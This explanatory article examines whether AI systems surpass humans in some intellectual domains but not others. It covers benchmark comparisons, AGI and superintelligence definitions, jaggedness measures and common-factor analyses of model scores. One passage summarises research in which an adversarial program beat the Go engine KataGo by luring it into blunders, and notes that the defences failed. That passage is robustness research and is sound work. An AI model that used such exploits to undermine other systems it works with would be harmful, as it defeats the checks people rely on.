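# Whether AI can surpass human intellectual ability in some domains but not others, and how emotions and values complicate the comparison

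## What does it mean to say that an AI surpasses human intellectual ability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, diagnosing an illness or proving a theorem. Researchers call the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time frontier models. Most frontier models today are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and, increasingly, from images. These models beat experts at some intellectual tasks and trail ordinary adults at others. The leading ones now outscore PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But when Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test of reading 180 analog clock faces, in September 2025, the best of eleven models read 13.3% correctly, compared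 with 89.1% for a baseline group of five people. A year later, the best model read 66.7% correctly, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026).

The question of whether AI is smarter than people cannot be answered as it stands, and more test results of the same kind would not change that. "AI surpasses humans" is incomplete in the same way as "Lyon is further". The claim can be checked only once the speaker specifies the domain, who or what AI is being compared with, the conditions and the standard of success.

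### The four parts of a comparison

A domain is a family of tasks that share a subject and a way of telling good answers from bad ones. Chess is a domain and so, more loosely, is medical diagnosis. A broad label such as "spatial reasoning" can cover several domains. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial reasoning by asking about the layout of a scene after a movement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the pooled accuracy of the human participants in every category of question about real scenes, but people outperformed all the models in their standard form on simulated scenes. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions, but it still gives reason to doubt that either result shows who is better at spatial reasoning in general.

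The conditions of a comparison are the time, tools and money each side may use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the diagnosis of published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* among the tasks where AI has passed the expert baseline. However, the physicians in that comparison were generalists working without search, and the figures come from a preprint by the system's own vendor. The result supports only the claim that the system diagnoses better than a generalist who may not look anything up. Doctors in practice can look things up and call a specialist. Cost matters too. A system that needs a thousand dollars of computing to match five minutes of a clerk's work equals the clerk only if the comparison allows it to spend that much.

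The standard of success can change the verdict even when everything else about the comparison stays the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When success had to be consistent over repeated attempts and closely related versions of the same prompt, the average for the top five dropped to 85.8%. Which figure matters depends on the job. A mathematician who can check every attempt and discard the failures needs only one good answer out of several, while a pharmacist filling prescriptions needs all of them to be good. A fair comparison would also hold people to the stricter standard, since they too make mistakes when they repeat a simple task many times.

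Whether an AI surpasses human ability also depends heavily on which people it is compared with. They may be average adults, experts, the best individual alive, or people working with tools and with each other. Reports of AI beating "humans" often omit this detail.

Whether an AI surpasses human ability depends on which people it is compared with. In the paper known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated the language models of September 2023 "Competent" at writing short essays, meaning at least as good as the median adult with the relevant skill. For English writing, that sample includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. The same models easily outperform the median of all the world's adults, most of whom cannot write a fluent English essay, but they lose to the best essayists. If those essayists can use the model, they can keep whatever it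 does well and rewrite the rest, so the model alone would do better only if their changes added nothing or made the draft worse. That can happen, but saying that a model outperforms expert writers who can use it is a far stronger claim than saying that it writes at least as well as the median skilled adult.

### Superiority in one domain and superiority in general

In everyday talk, people confuse domain-specific superiority with general superiority. An AI has domain-specific superiority when it performs better than the stated comparator in one domain, which implies nothing about any other domain. It has general superiority when it performs better than the stated comparator in virtually all domains of intellectual work. Both claims depend on the comparator, so a system could have general superiority over the average adult but not over experts.

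The usual term for a machine with broad ability is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but its users have never agreed on how capable such a machine has to be, so people can agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. According to Morris and colleagues, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term in the early 2000s for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, without specifying which tasks or which people. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which excludes abilities with no clear price. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes weak, partial and full AGI. A weak AGI works at about the average human level, a partial one does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, and a full one does roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at or beyond expert level.

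Morris and colleagues tried to replace the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people who have the skill. The other is generality, or the range of tasks over which it keeps that standard up. They filled in the grid as it stood in 2023:

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
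| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (spelling and grammar) | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
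| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

Level 0, below these, covers things that involve no AI, such as a pocket calculator's software. (Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the first version of the paper.) A general system reaches a level by meeting its standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. A "Competent" AGI could therefore play superhuman chess and still be at level 2, a mixed profile that a yes-or-no definition does not allow for.

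The grid doesn't resolve all of the difficulty. Applying the phrase "most cognitive tasks" requires a list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could place systems unambiguously without a standard benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the grid with treating generality explicitly. But it finds that the grid doesn't fully specify how percentiles correspond to levels, and that there is no settled procedure for who may revise the levels or change the benchmarks. The missing procedure matters more as systems approach a boundary between levels, because a change of benchmark could then move a system across it.

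### Superintelligence

The bottom right-hand corner of the grid, where an AI is better than every human at most things, is artificial superintelligence. The best-known definitions are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect that is far cleverer than even the most gifted people at almost everything, from dealing with others to making scientific discoveries and judging wisely. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes it more loosely as an intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every domain they care about. Both definitions require breadth, without which a pocket calculator would count as superintelligent. Computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess, as Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture on Bostrom's argument.

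Bostrom's early definition compares the machine with individual brains. He did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and they do worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

A later paper from Google DeepMind, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), includes such groups on the human side of the comparison. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every domain of human activity. It uses "AGI" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is the "Competent" row of the grid. The researchers consider current models already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI, and they expect the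 first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

Such a standard rises as technology improves, because better tools let people do more. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building a superintelligence and then handing it the task. They therefore fix the level of technology in their definition. Their ASI must reliably beat tens of thousands of experts who work together on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must finish much sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time. They considered another definition, on which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set this aside, partly because it could be a much stricter standard, and partly because people would still have to direct such a system towards results that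 people find worthwhile.

The year 2010 is arbitrary, but some cutoff date is necessary, because otherwise the group the AI is compared with would include the AI itself. A date in the past makes the experiment impossible to run, so anyone who claims that a system has reached ASI in this sense will have to argue from smaller comparisons.

### Whether "human-level" means anything

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a more basic objection, that "human-level" does not refer to a fixed level of ability. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to average their performance. Nor are humans general problem-solvers in any formal sense. They are good at what their surroundings have trained them for and very bad at other tasks, such as large-scale arithmetic. Replacing "human-level" with "able to solve any problem" does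 not help, because there are well-defined problems that no computer can solve in general.

Majumdar's alternative is to write the missing parts into the definition. Let μ be a distribution over tasks, which states how often each kind of task comes up. Let B be a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tool use, and let Π(τ, A; B) be the score of system A on task τ within that budget. The generality of A is then its expected score:

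G(A; B) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with each task τ drawn from μ.

Changing μ can change the result even when A stays the same. Majumdar also proves that a very small shift in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, though the proof does not show that this happens often in practice.

The objection holds against claims that say only "human-level". It is much weaker against claims that specify the people, tasks and budget involved, and Majumdar's own formula shows how to make such claims. Genewein and colleagues also offer a partial answer, arguing that rough definitions are enough for their purpose because AGI and ASI are far apart on any reasonable scale. This is persuasive about the gap between AGI and ASI, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular model in 2026 has just crossed the AGI line.

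### Accuracy, acceptance and values

So far the comparison has concerned capability, meaning how well a system performs a task under stated conditions. This is separate from acceptance, meaning that people adopt an AI's conclusion as a basis for belief or action. An accurate diagnostic program remains accurate if a hospital doesn't use it, and a chatbot with millions of devoted users may still be wrong. Morris and colleagues make a version of this distinction in their framework, which considers what a system could do rather than what it has been deployed to do, because law, ethics and social custom can keep a capable system out of use.

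Any conclusion an AI reaches raises three questions: whether it is more accurate than the one a person would have reached, whether people follow it, and whether they should. Greater accuracy does not guarantee that people should follow the conclusion, because they may be unable to tell that the AI is right in this case, or the decision may belong to somebody else.

The word "accurate" fits factual judgements, which are claims about what is or will be the case, better than value judgements, which are about what is good, right or worth pursuing. Suppose an AI forecasts that a woman of eighty with a slow-growing tumour has an 80% chance of being alive in three years if she has surgery and a 65% chance if she does not, and that surgery carries a one-in-five risk of leaving her unable to live alone. These are factual judgements, and doctors can test them by following many similar patients and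 counting how many survive and how many keep their independence. Whether she should have the operation is a value judgement, because it depends on how much she values her independence compared with a better chance of living longer. Another woman with an identical tumour and forecast could choose differently without either of them being mistaken about the facts. Philosophers dispute whether value judgements can be true or false, but counting survivors will not settle which woman chose well. Values also influence what the AI forecasts, since somebody had to decide that it should predict survival and independence rather than, for example, pain.

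## Can an uneven mind be ranked above or below a human one overall?

If one mind does at least as well as another in every domain and better in some, it ranks higher overall, whichever domains matter most. Decision theorists call this dominance. When each mind is better than the other in some domain, neither dominates, and ranking them requires weights that set how large a lead in one domain makes up for a deficit in another.

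People can be hard to rank overall too. An engineer who writes unreadable letters can't be ranked against a novelist who cannot do algebra until somebody decides how much algebra and prose are worth. The question seldom feels urgent with people because most of them share a broad pattern of abilities. For example, someone who can prove theorems can nearly always read a clock. AI systems do not follow this pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use the term "strange intelligence" for a mix of superhuman and subhuman ability, which can occur even within a single domain.

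### Measuring the unevenness

This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it by comparing a model with people task by task. People are uneven too, so a model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match theirs, and as jagged only if it departs from the human pattern.

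For each task i, let xᵢ be the model's score, mᵢ the mean score of a human sample and sᵢ the sample's standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the mean. The model's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which it beats or trails the human mean. The method then cuts off extreme values at a limit C, for instance 3:

zᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ))

The limit keeps one very high score from dominating the average. Suppose a program scores 40 standard deviations above people in arithmetic and one standard deviation below them in nine other domains. Its plain average is +3.1, which would rank it far above people overall. With C = 3, the average is −0.6. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and they suggest tying it to a human landmark such as the 99.9th percentile, which corresponds to a z-score of about 3.1.

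The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

J measures how uneven a model's abilities are, not how good they are. A system that scores two standard deviations below people on every task has a J of 0, and so does one that scores two standard deviations above them.

Morris and colleagues give an example with two tasks. The mathematics task is the 2025 AIME, an American competition exam with 15 problems. The human mean is 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or +1.99. The visual task is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. People average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%,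 so its z-score is −1.02. The second row below shows the results of the same calculation for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. The newer model is better on average, and it is also smoother because it gained far more in visual reasoning than in mathematics.

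Both models are now old and serve only to illustrate the method. The mathematics baseline is an expert one, since only strong students sit the AIME, while the visual baseline is a general human average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would almost certainly have been higher against ordinary adults, perhaps high enough to reach the limit C. Any average of the two columns therefore mixes comparisons with two different groups of people.

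### What the weights decide

The mean of 0.49 puts Gemini 2.5 Pro above the human mean overall, but only because it gives the two tasks equal weight. Let w be the weight on mathematics and 1 − w the weight on visual reasoning. The weighted average is above zero, and so above the human mean, when

1.99w − 1.02(1 − w) > 0

which means that w must exceed 1.02 / 3.01, or about 34%. Somebody who gives mathematics 40% of the weight will rank the model above people, and somebody who gives it 30% will rank the model below them. They can agree on every test score and still disagree about the ranking. For Gemini 3 Pro the weights don't matter, because both of its z-scores are positive. On these two tasks it dominates the human mean, though that implies nothing about a third task.

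When a model does better than people in one domain and worse in another, any overall verdict includes a value judgement about how much each domain is worth. More testing would make the z-scores more precise, but it wouldn't determine how much weight each domain should get.

A weighted average is one way to combine scores, but it lets a strong skill make up for a weak one, and some jobs don't allow that. An analyst who has to read figures off a chart and then calculate with them needs both skills, because even brilliant arithmetic is useless if the figures are misread. If the overall score is the lower of the two z-scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro falls below the human mean regardless of the weights.

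A particular user can base the weights on its own mix of tasks rather than on taste. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, points out that a benchmark uses one mix of tasks, while every organisation has its own. The system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation relies most on the tasks that the system handles worst. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 2% of letters and 30% of tables. Its error rate on a benchmark with equal numbers of each will be 16%. An accounts office whose work is nine-tenths tables will see about 27%, and a press office with the opposite mix will see about 5%. Gans concludes that providers should report performance by task category so that each organisation can apply its own weights.

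An office manager can count how often each task comes up, although she still has to judge how serious each kind of mistake is. No such count is possible when asking whether an AI outranks people in general, because that question isn't about a particular workload. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this difficulty is permanent. Any scheme for dividing up cognitive tasks, weighting them and combining the results may produce a precise figure, such as 3.56, but another scheme about as reasonable will produce a very different one.

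Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about close cases. Their argument is weaker when the profiles are lopsided, because the choice of weights does not matter if every reasonable set gives the same ranking. They themselves accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

The weights would matter less if scores in different domains all measured one underlying quantity, because researchers could then estimate it and rank minds by it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) denies that any such quantity exists. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he rejects the picture of intelligence as a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, people above them and AI about to climb past. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and nobody has a measure that would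 rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

That conclusion goes further than its premise. If a machine did better than people in every domain, "smarter than humans" would be a fair description of it, even if intelligence had a hundred separate dimensions. To rule this out, Kelly also needs to claim that no single machine will ever do it. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general machine will do worse at each task than a machine specialised for it. But the general machine could still do better than people at every task. He also draws an analogy with the industrial revolution, whose machines as a class outdo the human body although no single machine outdoes an average person at everything. The analogy shows that broad superiority doesn't follow automatically from many narrow victories,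 but it doesn't show that broad superiority is impossible.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) denies, as Majumdar does, that people are general problem-solvers. It argues that evolution fitted people for tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general only because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

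Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A comparison with an actual AI system has to use what brains can do within those limits, which is a different property from what they could do with unlimited resources, though the latter may be interesting in theory.

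Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of AGI. Such a system could learn to exceed people at anything important that they do, and could also take on useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. This has an advantage over a fixed list of tests, which developers can train for one at a time. But an overall ranking would still need weights, because a system might learn new games quickly and new languages slowly, and somebody has to decide which tasks are important.

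### A universal measure

In the most ambitious attempt to put all minds on one scale, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return, whether it is a person, a dog or a program. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

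The terms work as follows:

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, such as a game of chess or a game of guessing coin tosses. (In Majumdar's formula the same letter stood for a distribution over tasks.)
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
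- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A simple environment has a short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and one with a 30-bit program about one in a billion.

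Equal weights are impossible because E is infinite. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as part of intelligence, so their measure gives higher scores to agents that share it.

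The measure favours breadth over depth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well in one complicated environment, which has a tiny weight, and badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that it scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one, because that program gains a little in a huge number of simple environments.

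In principle, the formula can rank any two agents, however uneven their abilities. But nobody can calculate the exact score, because K is uncomputable, meaning that no program can work it out for every environment, so researchers can only approximate it. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that no system with finite resources could perform strongly across so many environments. This is a reason not to use the definition as an engineering target, but the formula could still rank systems that score far below the maximum.

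A more serious problem is that the weights depend only on the length of a program, not on what people care about, so a pointless game with simple rules counts for more than diagnosing a rare disease. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the measure. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score to give some formal grounding to their idea of a continuum of intelligence. They accept that actual systems may still be jagged relative to people, and they mention the option of limiting the set to tasks of current and future human interest, though choosing those tasks would require the value judgement that the formula avoids.

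### The common factor in test scores

The best evidence for a single quantity comes from tests on people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general intelligence, which he called g. Statisticians estimate g using the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Estimates of g from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and g strongly predicts education and job performance.

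Psychologists still dispute what g is. It may be a real capacity, such as how fast the brain processes information, that causes people's scores on different tests to rise and fall together. But the same pattern would also appear if each test drew on many small abilities and any two tests shared some of them, or if different abilities helped one another develop. On those two accounts, g summarises a person's scores but doesn't cause them.

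Similarly, AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on two benchmarks. The median is nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

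Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounts for about half of the variation in the index's data, and that every benchmark contributes to it positively. A much weaker second component separates models good at long computer tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic's Claude family.

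Later studies found a stronger common factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 versions of frontier models on twelve benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so the second result is not fully independent support for the first.

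This factor partly reflects when the models were released. Newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything, which produces correlations between any two benchmarks that both cover several years. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%, which is still large. Krakauer names other causes that have no counterpart in human testing, including overlap in the models' training text and developers' habit of optimising for known benchmarks.

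It is also unclear whether one factor is enough. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and similar work from their scores on the other eleven. Three factors predicted slightly better than one with a linear method, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, too few to establish that the common factor is splitting into several.

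Epoch AI describes two ways a strong common factor could arise. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

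Even in the deep world, a model could have huge gaps relative to people. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a science test and 10, 20 and 30 on a test of reading clocks, while people average 65 on science and 90 on clocks. The models' two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor accounts for all the variation between them. Yet every model scores above the human average on science and far below it on clocks. This is possible because the correlation depends only on whether the models that do better on one test also do better on the other, not on how far the models are from the human average.

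*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) analyzed AI models alongside nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and score near chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single index cannot produce both orders, so the one-dimensional version leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy. A version with four separate skills predicted held-out scores much better.

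The four-skill result is tentative. The data covered only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and the researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The best models ranked above the average person on the abstract-puzzle skill in six of ten runs and below in the other four. The evidence that more than one dimension is needed is much stronger, because it comes from the scores themselves, which put test-takers in opposite orders on different benchmarks.

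### An attempt at an agreed profile

A profile avoids some of these problems because it reports each domain separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in how well it uses them. Its list of domains comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of research into which human test scores vary together. The theory places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

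Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad domains and gave each 10% of the total score. Within each domain they specified tasks for the narrow abilities, many of which they adapted from tests for people. A system that earns the full 10% in every domain scores 100% and counts as an AGI. They applied the scheme to two OpenAI models:

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
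| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience and retain what was learned. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains and higher in seven, so GPT-4 could not rank higher overall however the domains were weighted.

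The test for AGI is close to a test of dominance, because a system has to reach the adult standard in every domain. Extra ability in mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory storage, so the weights don't affect whether a system qualifies. They do affect the score of any system that falls short. GPT-5 scores 57% under equal weights for the ten domains, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose in order to prioritize breadth. It would score 74% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each had 20% of the weight and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%. It would score 44% if memory storage had 30% and the other nine shared the rest equally.

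*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the scheme with taking its domains from a theory that the scheme's proponents cannot revise to suit themselves. But the proponents still have to decide how to adapt the human tests, weight the domains and combine the results. A list of human abilities can also miss abilities that people don't have, as Morris and colleagues warn about cognitive frameworks in general.

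*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but selects only five domains. It gives half of the weight to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of the four cognitive domains, so a system with full marks in those four but no ability to sense or move would get half of the available score. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills on purpose because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. Someone who thinks that human thought depends on having a body would object that this leaves out part of what should be measured.

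## Where does AI surpass people today, where does it fall short, and why is the pattern uneven?

Results for individual domains are more informative than an overall ranking, but they go out of date quickly because models can go from failing a test to scoring almost perfectly within a year. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the leading general-purpose models in November 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra did better on scientific research workflows, and Fable did better on physics reasoning and factual knowledge. Such rankings compare models only with each other, not with people.

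Two phrases for this unevenness have caught on. Topol and Mollick (2026), in *Ethan Mollick on AI*, credit "jagged frontier" to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The phrase comes from an experiment that he and others released in 2023 and later published as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026). Consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and produced better work on tasks inside the frontier, which the model could do well. On a task outside it, using the model made their answers less likely to be correct. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined "jagged intelligence" in 2024, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. He observed that AI does some things extremely well and fails badly at others, and that it isn't always obvious in advance which.

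### Where AI is ahead

Board games are the oldest case of AI surpassing people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. Chess and Go programs have become much stronger since.

But superhuman Go programs can still have weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program won more than 97% of its games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing well. Its best-known trick is to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games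 against KataGo without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. A follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024), tested that defence and two others. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the same ring. Go programs are therefore better than the best people at Go as people normally play it, but that does not make them unbeatable by people. Programs had been defeating champions for about six years before anybody found the flaw, so a long winning record against ordinary opponents is poor evidence that no such flaw exists.

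In mathematics, the change has been much more recent. FrontierMath contains hundreds of problems, from undergraduate to research level, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a corrected version.

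Tier 4 has no average human score, so human performance has to be estimated. Mathematicians wrote the problems and know the answers to their own, so the profession as a whole could solve most of the set. A single mathematician would probably fail most of the problems outside her field. The result is therefore good evidence that the model answers a broad range of hard questions better than any individual, but not that it outdoes the profession. The test also uses only questions with definite answers that a program can check. It leaves out choosing which questions are worth asking, which is a large part of a mathematician's work.

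ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier. In the results table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. People are often said to score 100%, but this is true only of a group. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and a task was included only if at least two of them solved it. A task could therefore qualify even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed. This check shows that people can solve the puzzles without training, but not what a typical person would score, so a model with 95.8% could score below the group as a whole and well above most of its members.

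### One model, two scores

The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, shows how much a comparison can depend on the conditions. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and then plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games, but when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%.

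On September 3, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model was the same, but it ran in different harnesses, the software that passes a model information and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

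Those headline figures also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. The full results separate the two effects:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness adds 35.9 percentage points at maximum effort. Extra reasoning helps a great deal when the model depends on its own notes, but makes almost no difference otherwise. This suggests that the model lost much of the score because it had to reconstruct its earlier thinking, not because it couldn't understand the games.

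Which score to use depends on the question. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same support, so it compares models with each other more fairly. But people don't lose their train of thought between moves when they play the games, which is a reason to prefer the other harness when comparing models with people. A company that wants to use the model will care about its score under whichever harness the company can buy.

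Astra did better than people on a separate measure, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Again, the choice of comparison matters, because the median tester is a lower bar than the best one.

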